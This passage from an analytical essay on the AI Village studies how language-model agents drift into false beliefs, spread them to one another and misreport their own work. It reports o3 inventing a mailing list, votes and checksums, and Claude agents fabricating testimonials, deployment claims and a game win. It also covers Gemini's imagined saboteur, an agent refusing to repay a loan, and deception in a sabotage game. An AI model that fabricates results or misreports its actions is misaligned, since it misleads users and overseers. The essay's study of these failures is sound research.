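The November profile is more pessimistic and says the retraction "didn't hold for long". It doesn't date a relapse, and its examples from later months involve false alarms rather than a returning adversary. Gemini denounced an "unauthorized" serial that turned out to be its own work. Twice it misread the output of a list command and panicked that its code repositories had vanished. In November it reported that the search and filters on the agents' new website were "completely broken", then conceded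 that its testing method was flawed.

Gemini's most productive months came in between. From 6 July its goal was to write a web serial. Its shell was broken, so it pasted chapters into the chat and Claude Opus 4.8 published them. The serial had passed 3,000 chapters by mid-October, and Gemini then moved on to further novels and more than 4,400 poems. It came to call its workaround a virtue, though a year earlier it had responded to similar computer trouble by pleading for rescue. The difference may be that this goal required little clicking, and another agent did most of it.

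### How a missed click can become an adversary

In her account of village memory, Kozobarich explains how an error of this kind can build up. Gemini might click just beside a button, see nothing happen, conclude that the button is broken, and write that down at the next memory consolidation. The next session starts with that note but no record of the click. When another click misses, Gemini has two recorded faults, which look like a pattern and suggest a common cause.

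Kozobarich and Horwitz report a similar case in which Gemini saw a chat icon on its toolbar where none existed, clicked on it, and opened the calculator. This became the "chat-to-calculator bug". Gemini also claimed to receive messages through the imaginary icon while using the real chat to tell others that it couldn't reach them. Such a short, memorable name probably survives summarizing better than the details that would have exposed the mistake.

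In laboratory work on agent memory, *ConMem* (2026) lists "over-inference" among the errors an agent can make when writing a memory, and reliance on stale memories among those it can make later. It proposes testing each note before saving it, by working out how the note would affect the agent's behavior in various future situations. On a benchmark of 1,079 candidate memories, the method beat existing ones but scored only 65% for accuracy averaged across categories. It's unclear how much it would have helped Gemini, because a warning about a broken button is useful if the button really is broken, and an agent can't tell that from the note alone.

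By June 2026 Gemini also counted its successes as evidence of the adversary. It took a normal page of search results to mean that the adversary filtered by keyword and that Gemini had outwitted it. Because Gemini treated both failures and successes as signs of the adversary, ordinary use of the computer couldn't prove its theory wrong. That would take a test with a possible result that the theory ruled out. According to AI Digest's summary, Gemini had never tried the simple web request that the other agents insisted on.

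Around August 2026, AI Digest published a guest post whose title describes Gemini's time in the village as "a Natural Case Study of Compounding Misalignment". "Compounding" fits a process in which each mistaken note makes the next one more likely. Village staff apparently rely on this analysis in *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, which compares the village with OpenAI agents that attacked the website Hugging Face that July. They report the conclusion that despair had pushed Gemini into misalignment.

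They reason that most village agents stay composed even when a goal is impossible, because nobody rewards or selects them for success. Gemini gets tangled up in easy tasks too, so it may find being a persistent agent impossible in itself. The calm months of writing fit this idea, since Gemini then had work it could do. But the history doesn't show that despair came first. An agent that had concluded its computer was under attack would also write desperate notes, and Gemini writes dramatically even when things go well. Carrigan passes on a warning from Larissa Schiavo that model self-reports are "not to be taken at face value", which applies to Gemini's reports of despair as well as its reports of sabotage.

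### Disposition, memory or a faulty machine

One explanation is that training gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a tendency to blame its tools. If so, the habit should have appeared before the model had much memory, which it did, and related models should share it. Gemini 3 Pro, which had its own memory, wrote that the village "evolves specific resistances" to its efforts. It asked for a human volunteer to reproduce its bugs. When the volunteer couldn't, Gemini 3 Pro recorded in its memory that it had debunked them itself and left out Binksmith's correction. Gemini 3.1 Pro treated a harmless note about discussion threads as a threat to its sanity.

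This is good evidence, but it isn't conclusive because the Geminis read each other's messages, so Gemini 3 Pro could have picked up the habit from the older model. Gemini 3.1 Pro also readily recognized the adversary as a delusion when another agent believed in it.

Memory better explains why the story escalated. A fixed tendency would produce roughly the same complaint every month, but over about a year, with the same weights, Gemini went from blaming a broken computer to blaming a hostile platform and then an intelligent enemy. The June correction also stayed in its memory, after which it stopped fighting the enemy and went back to its goals. Memory doesn't explain why Gemini 3 Pro developed similar ideas so quickly. That model had been in the village for only a few months when Kozobarich and Horwitz described it. Memory also doesn't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro kept blaming bugs after the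 correction was in its notes.

AI Digest also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a questionnaire in a direct conversation outside the village. The model described itself as "an architect of ideas" who loves fungal networks and obscure corners of the internet, and gave its favorite phrase as "The map is not the territory". It didn't mention persecution. That is some evidence against the idea that it is paranoid everywhere, but nothing was going wrong in that conversation. A better test would give a fresh copy of the model a computer to use for a few weeks.

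The remaining possible cause is the machine itself. Some of its faults were real, including the terminal problem of July 2025, the broken shell and a screen that went black in autumn 2026. According to the profile, Gemini's trouble with text input and browsers was real too. But if faults were the main cause, other users of the same computer should have run into them, and when the other agents tested it in June, they found the network working. Real faults may have mattered indirectly, because an agent that is occasionally right about a broken tool has some reason to suspect the tool next time.

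The most likely account combines these. Gemini is bad at using a graphical interface and tends to blame the interface, and many such judgments built up in its memory into a story about an enemy. Its actions did keep failing, but it was wrong to believe that the environment was resisting it. This would also explain why the June intervention only partly worked. The other agents disproved the existence of an adversary, but Gemini's clicks still missed, and it still needed a way to explain the misses.

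It is unclear how much the intervention itself helped. The village had only one Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all the agents were told to help it, so there was no untreated copy for comparison. The game goal also ended the same day, Hyphanet finally worked, and two weeks later Gemini got a goal that suited it, any of which could have improved its outlook. Fifteen agents may have been more than were needed, since Gemini had retracted quickly in December after a single message from Binksmith. A fork, meaning a new run from a copy of Gemini's memory from that morning, could have shown what would have happened without the intervention.

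### Mostly belief drift

Gemini's belief in an adversary meets the test for belief drift, since Gemini came to hold it falsely, kept it through many consolidations, and gave it up when it saw evidence. Gemini's neglect of the assigned game was goal drift, but most of that seems to follow from the belief. Defending a computer makes sense if it is under attack, and Gemini took up goals again once it decided that the attack wasn't real.

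Gemini 2.5 Pro's habit of blaming its tools first is harder to call any kind of drift, because it was there from the start and continued after every correction. It looks like a weakness in computer use combined with a tendency from training. Clicking more accurately would probably reduce the habit more than further arguing with the model would.

There are a few hints of a change in values. Gemini began installing Hyphanet to get past a blockade. After it accepted that there was no blockade, it continued the installation, published its retraction on the network under the title "A New Doctrine", and started a blog there. It seems to have kept pursuing a means after the original reason was gone, which is how Arike and colleagues fear that agents could acquire new goals. But the other agents were helping with the installation, and Gemini may simply have been finishing the job. Nothing suggests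 that Hyphanet was still a goal once Gemini had a book to write.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's habit of telling grand stories about itself has changed less than any of its beliefs. In November 2026 its memory described "a story of transformation forged in public failure", and this time the failures were four of its own code submissions, which it attributed to overconfidence. This account is more accurate than the "Day 252" entry but is written in the same style.

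All of this assumes that Gemini believes what it writes. Kozobarich and Horwitz noticed that its visible reasoning had begun to treat problems as misclicks while its chat messages and memory kept reporting bugs. If the reasoning is genuine, Gemini may have known that the bugs it reported were misclicks. They suspect instead that a smaller model rewrites the reasoning before anyone sees it, partly because some of the text opens with a reminder to act as Gemini 2.5 Pro. For questions about drift, the memory is a safer source than the visible reasoning because later sessions load it and act on it.

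### DeepSeek-V3.2 and o3

Staff name DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini as the most notable cases of goal drift in the village. DeepSeek promotes its own schemes and tries to recruit the other agents. On the day of the intervention, it had prepared five educational games about censorship-resistant technology and offered them about forty times, even after several agents had asked it to stop. It also offered to write Gemini a manifesto about the unbroken watch, until Claude Sonnet 4.6 objected.

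Unlike Gemini, DeepSeek left its task without a false belief to prompt it, and its behavior may not have changed much. In December 2025, when the agents could choose their own goals, it built a dashboard of village activity, and AI Digest's summary ranked it among the most effective agents at making practical tools. Its habit of building things for the group was useful then but became a nuisance under the next goal. Showing drift would require evidence that DeepSeek once kept to assigned goals that didn't suit it and later stopped. The next section covers its influence on other agents, which is a separate question.

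There is less evidence of drift in o3, OpenAI's model from early 2025. It would leave its assigned goals to work on spreadsheets, one of the failings that Tekofsky associates with the models of that period. No one has shown that this habit grew with its time in the village or depended on its memory. OpenAI's later models have done something similar. When the agents had to elect a leader in January 2026, all the GPT agents ran an infrastructure team for the election instead. Since several of the company's models share this preference for administrative work, it probably comes from their training, and o3 may well have had it when it joined the village.

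## Beliefs and habits that spread between agents

o3's spreadsheets mostly wasted its own time, but its false claims wasted everyone's, because the other agents believed them. This is contagion, the spread of a belief or habit from one agent to another through chat, shared files or memory.

The village's setup makes it easy for beliefs to spread. A claim posted in the chat reaches every agent in the room, and each may save it at its next memory consolidation without noting who made it or what it was based on. If an agent then copies the claim into a shared document, others who find it there may take it as independent confirmation, even though it all came from one agent.

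### The 93-person mailing list

In May 2025 the village's four agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* recounts how o3, which was supposed to find a venue, made up a budget, a phone and finally a mailing list of 93 people. When o3 told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet took this as an instruction to make one. It created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the story's title, so a file now existed that matched o3's false claim.

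All four agents searched for the missing contacts for four days, although viewers repeatedly told them that there was no list. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* says that o3 reported checksums, codes computed from a file's contents, for files that did not exist. On 13 June Binksmith wrote to the agents about sign-up responses they believed they had lost, apparently part of the same confusion. He thought that "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory".

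The agents also acted on the belief. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the staff helpdesk. Sonnet added three venues, and o3 added local media. Eventually they accepted that the list had never existed. Two days before the event, Opus 4 opened the sign-up form and found eight real RSVPs.

Tekofsky blames "sycophantic agreement" and estimates that the search took more than eight hours of every agent's time, which fits four days of two hours each. The sources disagree on the dates. In AI Digest's model-written summary, the agents were looking for the list on 3 June, a week before staff told them to drop the venue search, but the staff's own recap places the list after that instruction. If the summary is right, the belief may have lasted well over four days.

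This is the clearest published case of contagion in the village. Models from three companies could hardly have come up with the same 93 contacts independently. Staff trace the claim to o3, and the other models could read it in the chat. The claim may have started as a mistake by o3, since Tekofsky found that it would fill gaps with plausible placeholder data and later treat the data as real.

Staff removed o3 after months of this. Its last day was 28 November 2025 according to its memory, and 30 November according to AI Digest's *o3*. In its final weeks, o3 was still drawing other agents into its own work. The village's goal was to write blogs, but *The Best Lack All Conviction* describes the agents spending most of their time on a broken software pipeline that o3 had kept from an October project on poverty.

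o3 may not have been unusually persuasive, though. The other agents agreed to 96% of its 192 requests and followed through on 71%, but o3 itself agreed to all 51 of the requests they made of it. In 2025, agents seem to have said yes to almost anything.

### How a record protects a false claim

Agents can also exaggerate a claim as they pass it on. In autumn 2025 the agents offered charities a website for checking eligibility for benefits, and Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection. According to Kozobarich, the agents treated the reply as "social proof", wrote in memory that all future outreach should mention it, and eventually told people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

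Most of these emails came from Claude models, but AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* found the same pattern in what GPT-5's seven emails said about Heifer. GPT-5 probably picked up the story from the group, though it may have misread the rejection the same way on its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven emails, and they were truthful, so agents exposed to a false claim evidently don't always repeat it.

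Shared records can also make mistakes harder to correct. Kozobarich describes agents that spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated. When people told them it didn't exist, they took this as gaslighting. One of the agents later wrote a village history, in which it praised them because they "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". An agent that joined later and read this history could learn to distrust staff corrections without having seen the original mistake.

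### Contagion or a common cause

Agents can also act alike without influencing each other, because they share a model family, a prompt or a fault. Kozobarich noticed that when one agent announces it is wrapping up for the day, others do the same. They may be copying it, but they also follow the same schedule. Tekofsky reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's complaints about broken interfaces led other agents to doubt their own computers. Those agents also had to use a graphical interface, which models of that time handled badly, so some of their doubts may have come from their own misclicks.

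A belief can only have spread from one agent to another if the first agent held it earlier and the second was exposed to it by reading the message or file. Meeting both conditions doesn't prove that it spread, because two agents can develop the same habit independently and one of them will still be first. The evidence is stronger when the belief is oddly specific, like the 93 contacts, or when agents that weren't exposed don't develop it.

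Staff came closest to testing whether habits spread between agents with a 2025 contest to play as many games as possible. Agents announced which games they were winning, and others switched to those games. When staff reran the goal without letting agents share information in the chat, each agent stuck with whatever game it had landed on first. This is good evidence that the chat caused the copying, though Tekofsky doesn't say how many reruns there were. Copying helped in this case, as the agents that did it scored more than they would have alone.

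From 16 March to 6 July 2026, staff kept the agents in two chat rooms, which created a natural experiment on how habits spread. A habit that spreads through chat should at first stay in one room, while a habit caused by a shared prompt should appear in both. The rooms did behave differently. AI Digest's *Organise an event!* reports that agents in one room, #rest, made 253 web pages during a June event with 15 human guests, documenting every minute of it. But staff had sorted the agents by capability, and the two rooms often did different work, so a difference between them doesn't establish that a habit spread through chat.

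A more informative test would be to take a habit found only in #rest before the rooms merged on 6 July and check whether agents from #best adopted it afterward. The new goals and longer days that began at the same time would still complicate the comparison. No one seems to have published a comparison of the rooms, so none of the cases here passes that test.

### False doubts and false accusations

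One agent's mistake can also make another give up a true belief. On 27 November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 reported in the chat that it had answered a reader's comment on its blog. Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought the comment was on its own blog, couldn't find it there, and said at 10:54 that the comment didn't appear to exist. Three minutes later, Opus began to doubt that it had replied. It then misread a page on Substack, decided that it had hallucinated its reply, and published a post saying so. A reader pointed out that the reply was real, and Opus passed on the correction just after noon.

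This case passes the tests of order and exposure, and the events can be timed almost to the minute. Both agents are Claude models, which tend to confuse themselves with each other. That tendency explains Sonnet's mistake, but not why Opus started to doubt a correct memory right after reading Sonnet's message.

Contagion is harder to establish in a game from March 2026, in which agents built a video game together while secret saboteurs tried to sneak in references to eggs. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes how DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to see "EGG" in the blank spaces of a script by GPT-5. Every other agent joined it in voting GPT-5 out, although GPT-5 was never a saboteur. DeepSeek introduced the evidence, but GPT-5 had been unusually quiet because of technical problems and the others were already suspicious of it, so they may have needed little persuading.

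In the same game, Sonnet 4.5 accidentally told the chat that it was a saboteur and then denied having said so. Claude Opus 4.6 presented the timestamped logs, which the agents could all have checked. Other agents still began to doubt the evidence, and the one that had first noticed the confession apologized for "amplifying unverified information".

Tekofsky also calls refusal "contagious", because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to play a saboteur and Sonnet 4.5 also refused the next day. The order is consistent with influence, but both are Sonnet models that had been given the same uncomfortable role, so they might have refused independently for the same reason. Both later played the role willingly.

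Village staff have since said that DeepSeek dupes other agents at the highest rate they have been able to detect. That ranks the agents as sources of false beliefs, but identifying contagion also requires knowing whether the duped agents kept those beliefs.

### The unpaid loan

In August 2026 a false belief spread among agents that had different jobs. Claude Opus 4.6 was trading on Manifold, the play-money prediction market, and had taken out a loan there. GLM-5.2 was looking after the well-being of the other agents, and Opus 4.5 was writing on Substack. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by an outside observer, floomf2653, reconstructs what happened from the village recordings.

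| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 August, 11:51 | Opus 4.6 notices that the loan is due the next day and considers selling a large bet at a loss |
| 13:55 | Someone hacks its Manifold account and sends away most of its play money |
| 14:24 | Opus 4.5 relays a user's request that Opus 4.6 send everything it has to the lender, and Opus 4.6 refuses to act on a relayed message |
| 15:16 | GLM-5.2 tells Opus 4.6 that a second such request is an attempt to get around its refusal |
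| 15:24 | GLM-5.2 warns the chat of "a coordinated 3-party pressure campaign" |
| 15:57 | Opus 4.6 changes "IGNORE ALL SPAM" in its memory to "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign" |
| 7 August, 09:42 | Opus 4.5 finds its own message about paying the lender, doesn't remember it, and suspects a hack |
| 12:07 | Opus 4.6 says it won't repay the loan even if someone gives it the full amount |

Opus 4.5 had sent that message itself. It had told two other users to email Opus 4.6 directly from then on but forgot to tell this user, so the conversation ended with the request for money. By the next morning the agents had agreed that they were resisting a pressure campaign, and the request didn't fit that belief. GLM-5.2, which had been keeping a numbered list of manipulation attempts, accepted the claim that Opus 4.5 had been impersonated. A draft post by three of the agents counted the supposed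 impersonation as instance 66.

The draft also wrongly described dozens of payments from Manifold users as a spontaneous effort to restore what the hacker had taken. The site charges 10 units of play money to send a message, and these users were paying to tell Opus 4.6 to honor its debt. One of them had sent 5,000 for that purpose.

floomf2653 argues that the hack and GLM-5.2's warnings led directly to the refusal to repay. The warnings do seem to have influenced Opus 4.6's memory, which took up the idea of a campaign 33 minutes after GLM-5.2 announced one. That passes the tests of order and exposure.

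It is less clear that the warnings caused the refusal. Opus 4.6 said that paying would contradict its goal, but it had the same goal on the morning of 6 August, when it was still looking for a way to repay. The hack is a more plausible alternative, since it could have made Opus 4.6 suspicious of everyone who asked for money. Running copies of Opus 4.6 from its memory just after the hack, with and without GLM-5.2's messages, could show whether the warnings or the hack led it to refuse.

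If the warnings did cause the refusal, contagion also made Opus 4.6 drift over time. The new rule stayed in its memory the next day, and floomf2653 thinks that by then Opus 4.6 saw repayment as giving in to coercion rather than as being honest. That would be a change in values as well as beliefs, though it was based on a mistaken view of what the users wanted.

### Nicknames and a newcomer

Some of the habits that spread are harmless. In mid-2026 Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a bestiary of the village that gave each agent an animal, and described itself as "Owl in a Library at Closing Time". AI Village reports that the agents, especially the Claudes, have since playfully called themselves by their animal's name or emoji. The nicknames have a known source and are too arbitrary for the agents to have chosen independently, so they almost certainly spread from one agent to the others. The Claudes' shared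 training may explain why they adopted the nicknames more than the other agents did.

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a more doubtful case. It joined on 22 April 2026, in the last days of the second fundraiser. Tekofsky writes that it achieved little "except possibly picking up every bad habit in the group", meaning spamming message boards for AI agents and then waiting. It also published five articles about verification and trust on its first day, according to AI Digest's *Kimi K2.6*. The other agents were already preoccupied with proving that their fundraiser was trustworthy.

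Kimi was certainly exposed to these habits, but it also had the same goal and outreach rules as the other agents. In November, long after the fundraiser, it was still checking everything and waiting for instructions. It may have learned this from the group and kept it, or it might have behaved that way anywhere.

In a questionnaire that Kimi filled out alone, it said it made slightly broken things and was probably the wrong agent for anyone who wanted someone to "nod along". In the village, it became strict about procedure and agreed to 89% of the 148 requests it received from others. The group may have influenced it, but running a second Kimi on the same goal without the chat would be a better test.

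### Less automatic cooperation

In 2025 the agents usually worked together even when they were supposed to compete. During the merchandise contest, models from every company helped their rivals. By summer 2026 they sometimes agreed to collaborate and sometimes committed to competing. Village staff say they are not yet sure what causes the difference.

AI Digest's counts suggest at most a modest change in how often agents agree to each other's requests. The other agents agreed to 96% of o3's requests in 2025 and to 85% of Kimi's 82 requests in 2026. But this compares only two agents, which asked for different things. Kimi also spent much of the summer recruiting volunteers for its experiments on unusual prompts, and most of the agents politely declined.

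Roster changes could account for much of the shift, because most of the models that competed in 2025 had left. Staff also assigned the agents separate goals in July 2026, which gave each one less reason to spend time on a colleague's project. Agents may also have learned from bad experiences or copied each other's refusals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was there in both summers, so comparing how it answered requests in each would at least remove the effect of new models.

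Memory can also push agents toward agreement. In May 2026, when the agents were training their own leader, GPT-5.5 proposed an inadequate specification for the leader. Opus 4.7, then one of the most capable models, immediately agreed and expanded the specification. Staff think Opus 4.7's memory had primed it to seek consensus and avoid distractions.

### When agents correct each other

Agents can also catch mistakes through the same chat that spreads them, as they did with Gemini 2.5 Pro's imaginary adversary in June 2026. AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, a profile of DeepSeek-V3.2, concludes that the model's errors "usually surfaced through other agents' audits". DeepSeek once reported that it had posted seven technical comments on GitHub and received a reply, but Claude Opus 4.8 checked and found that nothing had been posted. DeepSeek's self-assigned score for its success at building relationships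 then dropped from 98 to about 30. Kimi K2.6 discovered that a collaborator's "replication results" came from a script that generated random numbers.

In both cases, an agent checked the page or program that a claim was supposedly based on. Opus 4 did the same when it opened the sign-up form in 2025. The agents that believed in a pressure campaign did not check the messages carefully enough and relied on each other's reading of them. GLM-5.2, which did much to spread that belief, was also one of three agents that repeatedly warned DeepSeek against scoring its relationships.

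DeepSeek did not follow that advice. It apologized and described its system differently, but kept counting. The agents seem better at correcting each other's factual errors than each other's habits. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra asked DeepSeek to stop filling the chat with status updates, and it posted eight more after the second request.

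## What agents report compared with what they did

Many of the false claims described so far came to light because someone compared an agent's words with an inbox, a web page or a screen. Without such a check, a reader has only narration, meaning what an agent says or writes about its own actions. A researcher looking for drift has to know when narration is enough and when they need ground truth, meaning what happened, as established independently of the agents.

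Village agents narrate in four main ways:

| Form | Good evidence of | Weak evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Chat message | What the agent told the others, and when | Whether it did what it described |
| Visible reasoning | An intention, if the agent states one | The absence of an intention, if it states none |
| Memory entry | What the agent's next session starts from | What happened in earlier sessions |
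| Public post or email | What the agent told outsiders | Whether it was true, or whether an email arrived |

Visible reasoning is the hardest of these to use. Staff often work from summaries of it, and Gemini's visible reasoning may be a rewrite by another model. If an agent writes that it will make something up and then does so, that is strong evidence of intent. When no such statement appears, the summary may have omitted it, or the model may never have put the intention into words.

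Public claims are easier to check because strangers can respond to them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet once reported that it had sent outreach emails and set up Instagram and Google pages for its store, and a fan wrote to tell it that none of this had happened.

### The November 2025 study

That example comes from Tekofsky's article *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, the fullest study of false narration that AI Digest has published. She looked mainly at emails that agents had tried to send over two weeks to promote first a benefits eligibility checker and then a puzzle game. She compared the emails with the replies, the agents' visible reasoning and their memories. She also drew on earlier goals in which agents had reported their own progress.

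Four Claude agents (3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5) tried to send the roughly 300 emails, most of which contained false claims. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent only seven each, and o3 sent none. Tekofsky doesn't say how many of the 300 came from each Claude agent, how she chose which emails to read, how many false claims she found, or whether anyone else checked her judgments. The article is good evidence that false claims were common, but it can't support a precise rate.

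Gemini's emails were truthful, but that may be partly because it wrote so few. When the Claudes promoted the game, most of them were accurate at first and started making things up after about five to ten emails. Tekofsky thinks GPT-5 might have made more outrageous claims if it had sent dozens, and the same could be true of Gemini. She still calls Gemini the most honest agent so far, except in what it says about bugs.

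The Claudes gradually started making things up in their emails, which could be drift if their notes on earlier emails led them to exaggerate in later ones. But Tekofsky doesn't trace the change through their memories, and a model copying the style of emails still in its context could produce the same pattern.

The article's subtitle in the AI Village newsletter is "Errors, hallucinations, and lies in the AI Village", but Tekofsky doesn't sort her examples into these groups. She gives a firm test only for lies, which requires an agent to state in its reasoning that it intends to lie and then do so. When she wrote the article, staff had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours and had not noticed any case that met this test.

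Tekofsky's examples show why the groups are hard to separate. Heifer International, the charity whose rejection became "social proof", had turned down two agents in separate replies. Opus 4.1 understood its reply as a refusal. Sonnet 4.5 wrongly inferred that the charity must at least have reviewed the tool, and a reader can see the mistake in its reasoning. Opus 4.1 then repeated Sonnet's version, which it had no particular reason to doubt. But its own memory also recorded the rejection, and over dozens of emails it went on to claim that Heifer was "deploying globally". Her best explanation is doublethink, in which a model holds two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

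Haiku 4.5 claimed in emails that major healthcare organizations had deployed the game, and 3.7 Sonnet wrote testimonials from teachers who didn't exist. Misreading can't explain these claims. When 3.7 Sonnet made up engagement numbers, its reasoning gave only their purpose, "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", and didn't mention that they were false.

Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* argues that a hallucination is a model's best guess, made while it knows the guess is probably wrong. It cites research in which models activated features related to deception while hallucinating. This explanation fits the email addresses the Claudes made up, since a charity has a real address that the agent might guess. It fits the testimonials less well, because there was no real testimonial to guess.

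Staff later searched 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning, according to Tekofsky's review of 2025. They found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intent to fabricate something, such as a web address or an action it never took, and then did so. That is about one summary in 1,700, but the ratio doesn't measure how often agents lie, since many summaries presumably cover routine clicks and an agent can deceive without stating its intent. Tekofsky doesn't break the cases down by model or date, so they can't show whether agents became more honest over time.

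The November article also describes two cases that come close to a test for drift, because o3 started both with a fresh memory. In one, it got stuck opening a Twitter account and proposed a made-up name and password. In the other, it had to create a personal website and invented a person called Alex Doe. According to AI Digest, none of the other agents has this habit. Since o3 did it without any village history, the habit probably comes from the model. Memory may explain why o3 later takes its made-up data for real. Tekofsky found that it did this "a lot" but gives no number.

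Some of o3's claims also worked in its favor. When viewers encouraged a public vote on whether o3 should keep leading the 2025 event, it reported that it had won, without looking at the votes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked and found that nine of the 13 votes were against o3.

### A victory at Mahjong

In August 2025 the agents had a week to complete as many games as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 tried Mahjong Solitaire, in which the player clears a board by removing matching pairs of tiles. According to AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025), Opus 4.1 reported that it had "made good progress matching pairs" on a board with 144 tiles and 15 open matches. Those numbers may well be right, since they describe the board before the first move. But according to Binksmith's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, Opus 4.1 clicked on tiles that didn't match, never removed a pair,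 and after a while declared victory.

The false claim then got into the village's own history when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the timeline's summary of the week. Sonnet 4.5 named Opus 4.1 the likely winner with two completed games, Mahjong and 2048, though according to the same summary Opus 4.1 had reached only a 256 tile in 2048, three doublings short of finishing. Sonnet 4.5 also credited Claude Opus 4 with winning Minesweeper in 108 seconds, but Binksmith looked at the screen and saw that Opus 4 had flagged four of the ten mines. By his count, no agent won any game that week.

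AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.1*, a profile also written by Sonnet 4.5, repeats the claim of a Mahjong win and adds that the agent mentioned the win about seventeen times. Both texts carry the usual warning about errors, but these errors are systematic, presumably because Sonnet 4.5 worked from logs full of the agents' narration and treated it as fact. Much of the public information about the later goals comes from summaries like these.

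Opus 4.1 may have believed its claim too. These models read screens badly, and Binksmith thinks Opus 4 made an honest mistake when it misread a dashboard and reported double its actual T-shirt sales. But misreading alone should produce false failures about as often as false successes, and his impression is that agents hallucinate success much more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to make the opposite error, declaring working games broken. Poor screen reading alone would not make two models wrong in opposite directions, so each probably has its own expectation of how things will turn out.

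The Mahjong claim isn't evidence of drift, because Opus 4.1 made it in its first week. Its predecessor, Opus 4, had already claimed to have completed 95 benchmark tests, often after doing only a small part of the work.

### An experiment without conditions

On 8 September 2025 the agents received the goal of designing, running and writing up an experiment on people. They chose to study how far people trust recommendations from AI. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* describes a 3 × 3 × 2 design with 18 conditions and 90 versions of the material across five scenarios. The agents calculated that they needed 126 participants, or seven per condition. They planned to assign people to conditions by the last digit of their birth year.

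The agents got 39 responses. On 19 September, the last day, Opus 4.1 exported the data and found no record of which condition each person had been in. The agents had asked for the digit but never built a step that used it, so everyone had taken the same survey. In *Research Robots*, Tekofsky explains that when the agents scaled down their plan, they lost track of the goal and merged the recruitment form with the experiment. The digit stayed in the survey, which apparently asked participants how they felt about it.

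In their final report, the agents called this an "unrecoverable data collection error". That is misleading, because the survey collected what it was built to collect. Opus 4.1 had written the survey, and Tekofsky thinks the model had forgotten leaving the conditions out.

The project's documents gave readers good reason to think that an experiment was under way. There were six versions of the sample-size calculation, and according to its profile, Opus 4.1 wrote an analysis program with 17 functions. But these documents described the plan, and nobody compared the plan with the survey. In a pilot, Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.7 Sonnet filled out the survey themselves. Opus 4.1 analyzed the three responses and concluded that the sample was biased because all the participants were young and preferred not to state their gender.

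Agents outside the village also assume that an action achieved its goal. In *Agents of Chaos*, a set of eleven case studies, an agent disabled its entire email client to protect confidential information but did not properly check that the information was gone.

In another kind of false report, the agents' plans promised participants payment, confidentiality and ethics approval, none of which the agents had. Staff caught this before it could do much harm, but had to send three messages to keep the agents from misleading people. GPT-5 also wrote a survey that promised payment and mentioned an ethics board, but never sent it to anyone.

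### What a false memory can show

Throughout the experiment, the agents complained that links to their shared documents kept breaking. They labeled this bug B-026, and o3 made a graph in which links mostly failed on the sixth use. Tekofsky thinks the most likely cause is that the agents cut off or garbled the links when they condensed their memories, and she suspects that o3 made up the counts. A damaged link leads to an error page, but when an agent garbles a sentence about what it did, the sentence still reads well, so the next session has no sign that it is wrong.

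Repeated summaries can also undo a correction, because they keep conclusions and drop the reasons for them. In 2025 staff told Gemini 2.5 Pro that whenever something failed, it should assume by default that it had made a mistake. It did better for a while, with this rule at the top of its memory. By late August, according to Binksmith, the "assume operator error" rule had disappeared over many rewrites, and Gemini was seeing bugs everywhere again. Someone reading its memory then might have found a long list of bugs and no sign that anyone had questioned them.

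An agent can record something false even after staff have supplied the facts. In the sabotage game of March 2026, a technical failure led the agents to vote out the copy of Claude Opus 4.5 that ran on Claude Code. A staff member confirmed the next day that the failure was real, but Kozobarich found that one agent still noted in its memory that the copy had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

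An agent's failure to remember doing something is also weak evidence that it didn't do it. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a profile written by a Claude model, reports that the agent rediscovered a major work of its own and wrote, "I have zero memory of making it." The agent also built a Liminal Archive that grew to 44,363 chambers. The profile cites the Archive as an example of output that outgrows its audience and doesn't describe what the chambers hold, so it's unclear whether the Archive worked like a memory palace, the old technique of remembering things by placing them in imagined rooms. It could help the agent remember only if the agent revisited it.

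The Archive may be one of the virtual worlds that the agents built in spring 2026. AI Digest's *Perform novel research!* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 expanded one such world to 1.26 million "secrets". At that size, a person could check only a sample of what an agent claims to have made.

A false memory is still good evidence of what an agent now believes, because the agent loads it in each new session and acts on it. In the week of the Mahjong claim, o3 spent nearly all its time looking for a spreadsheet called "Environment Matrix", because its memory was full of tasks about the file from the holiday before. When staff told it to follow the goal, it played 2048 for one session and then resumed the search. Binksmith thinks the file probably never existed. The memory was nearly worthless as a record of the holiday, but anyone who read it at the start of the week could have predicted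 what o3 would do.

An agent's reports can also help researchers date its beliefs. On 25 May 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a "Filesystem Write Revocation attack", which AI Digest considers almost certainly an ordinary disk problem. The report is weak evidence about the disk, but it suggests that Gemini already believed in an attacker four weeks before the other agents talked it out of the idea.

An agent's memory is a weaker guide to its later behavior when the memory contradicts itself. Opus 4.1's memory held both the charity's rejection and the claim of social proof, so a reader could not have known which one would appear in its emails. Agents also ignore their own notes, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it sent duplicate feedback. The safest approach is to treat a memory entry as a prediction about the next session and check it against what the agent did.

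### Whether newer models report more truthfully

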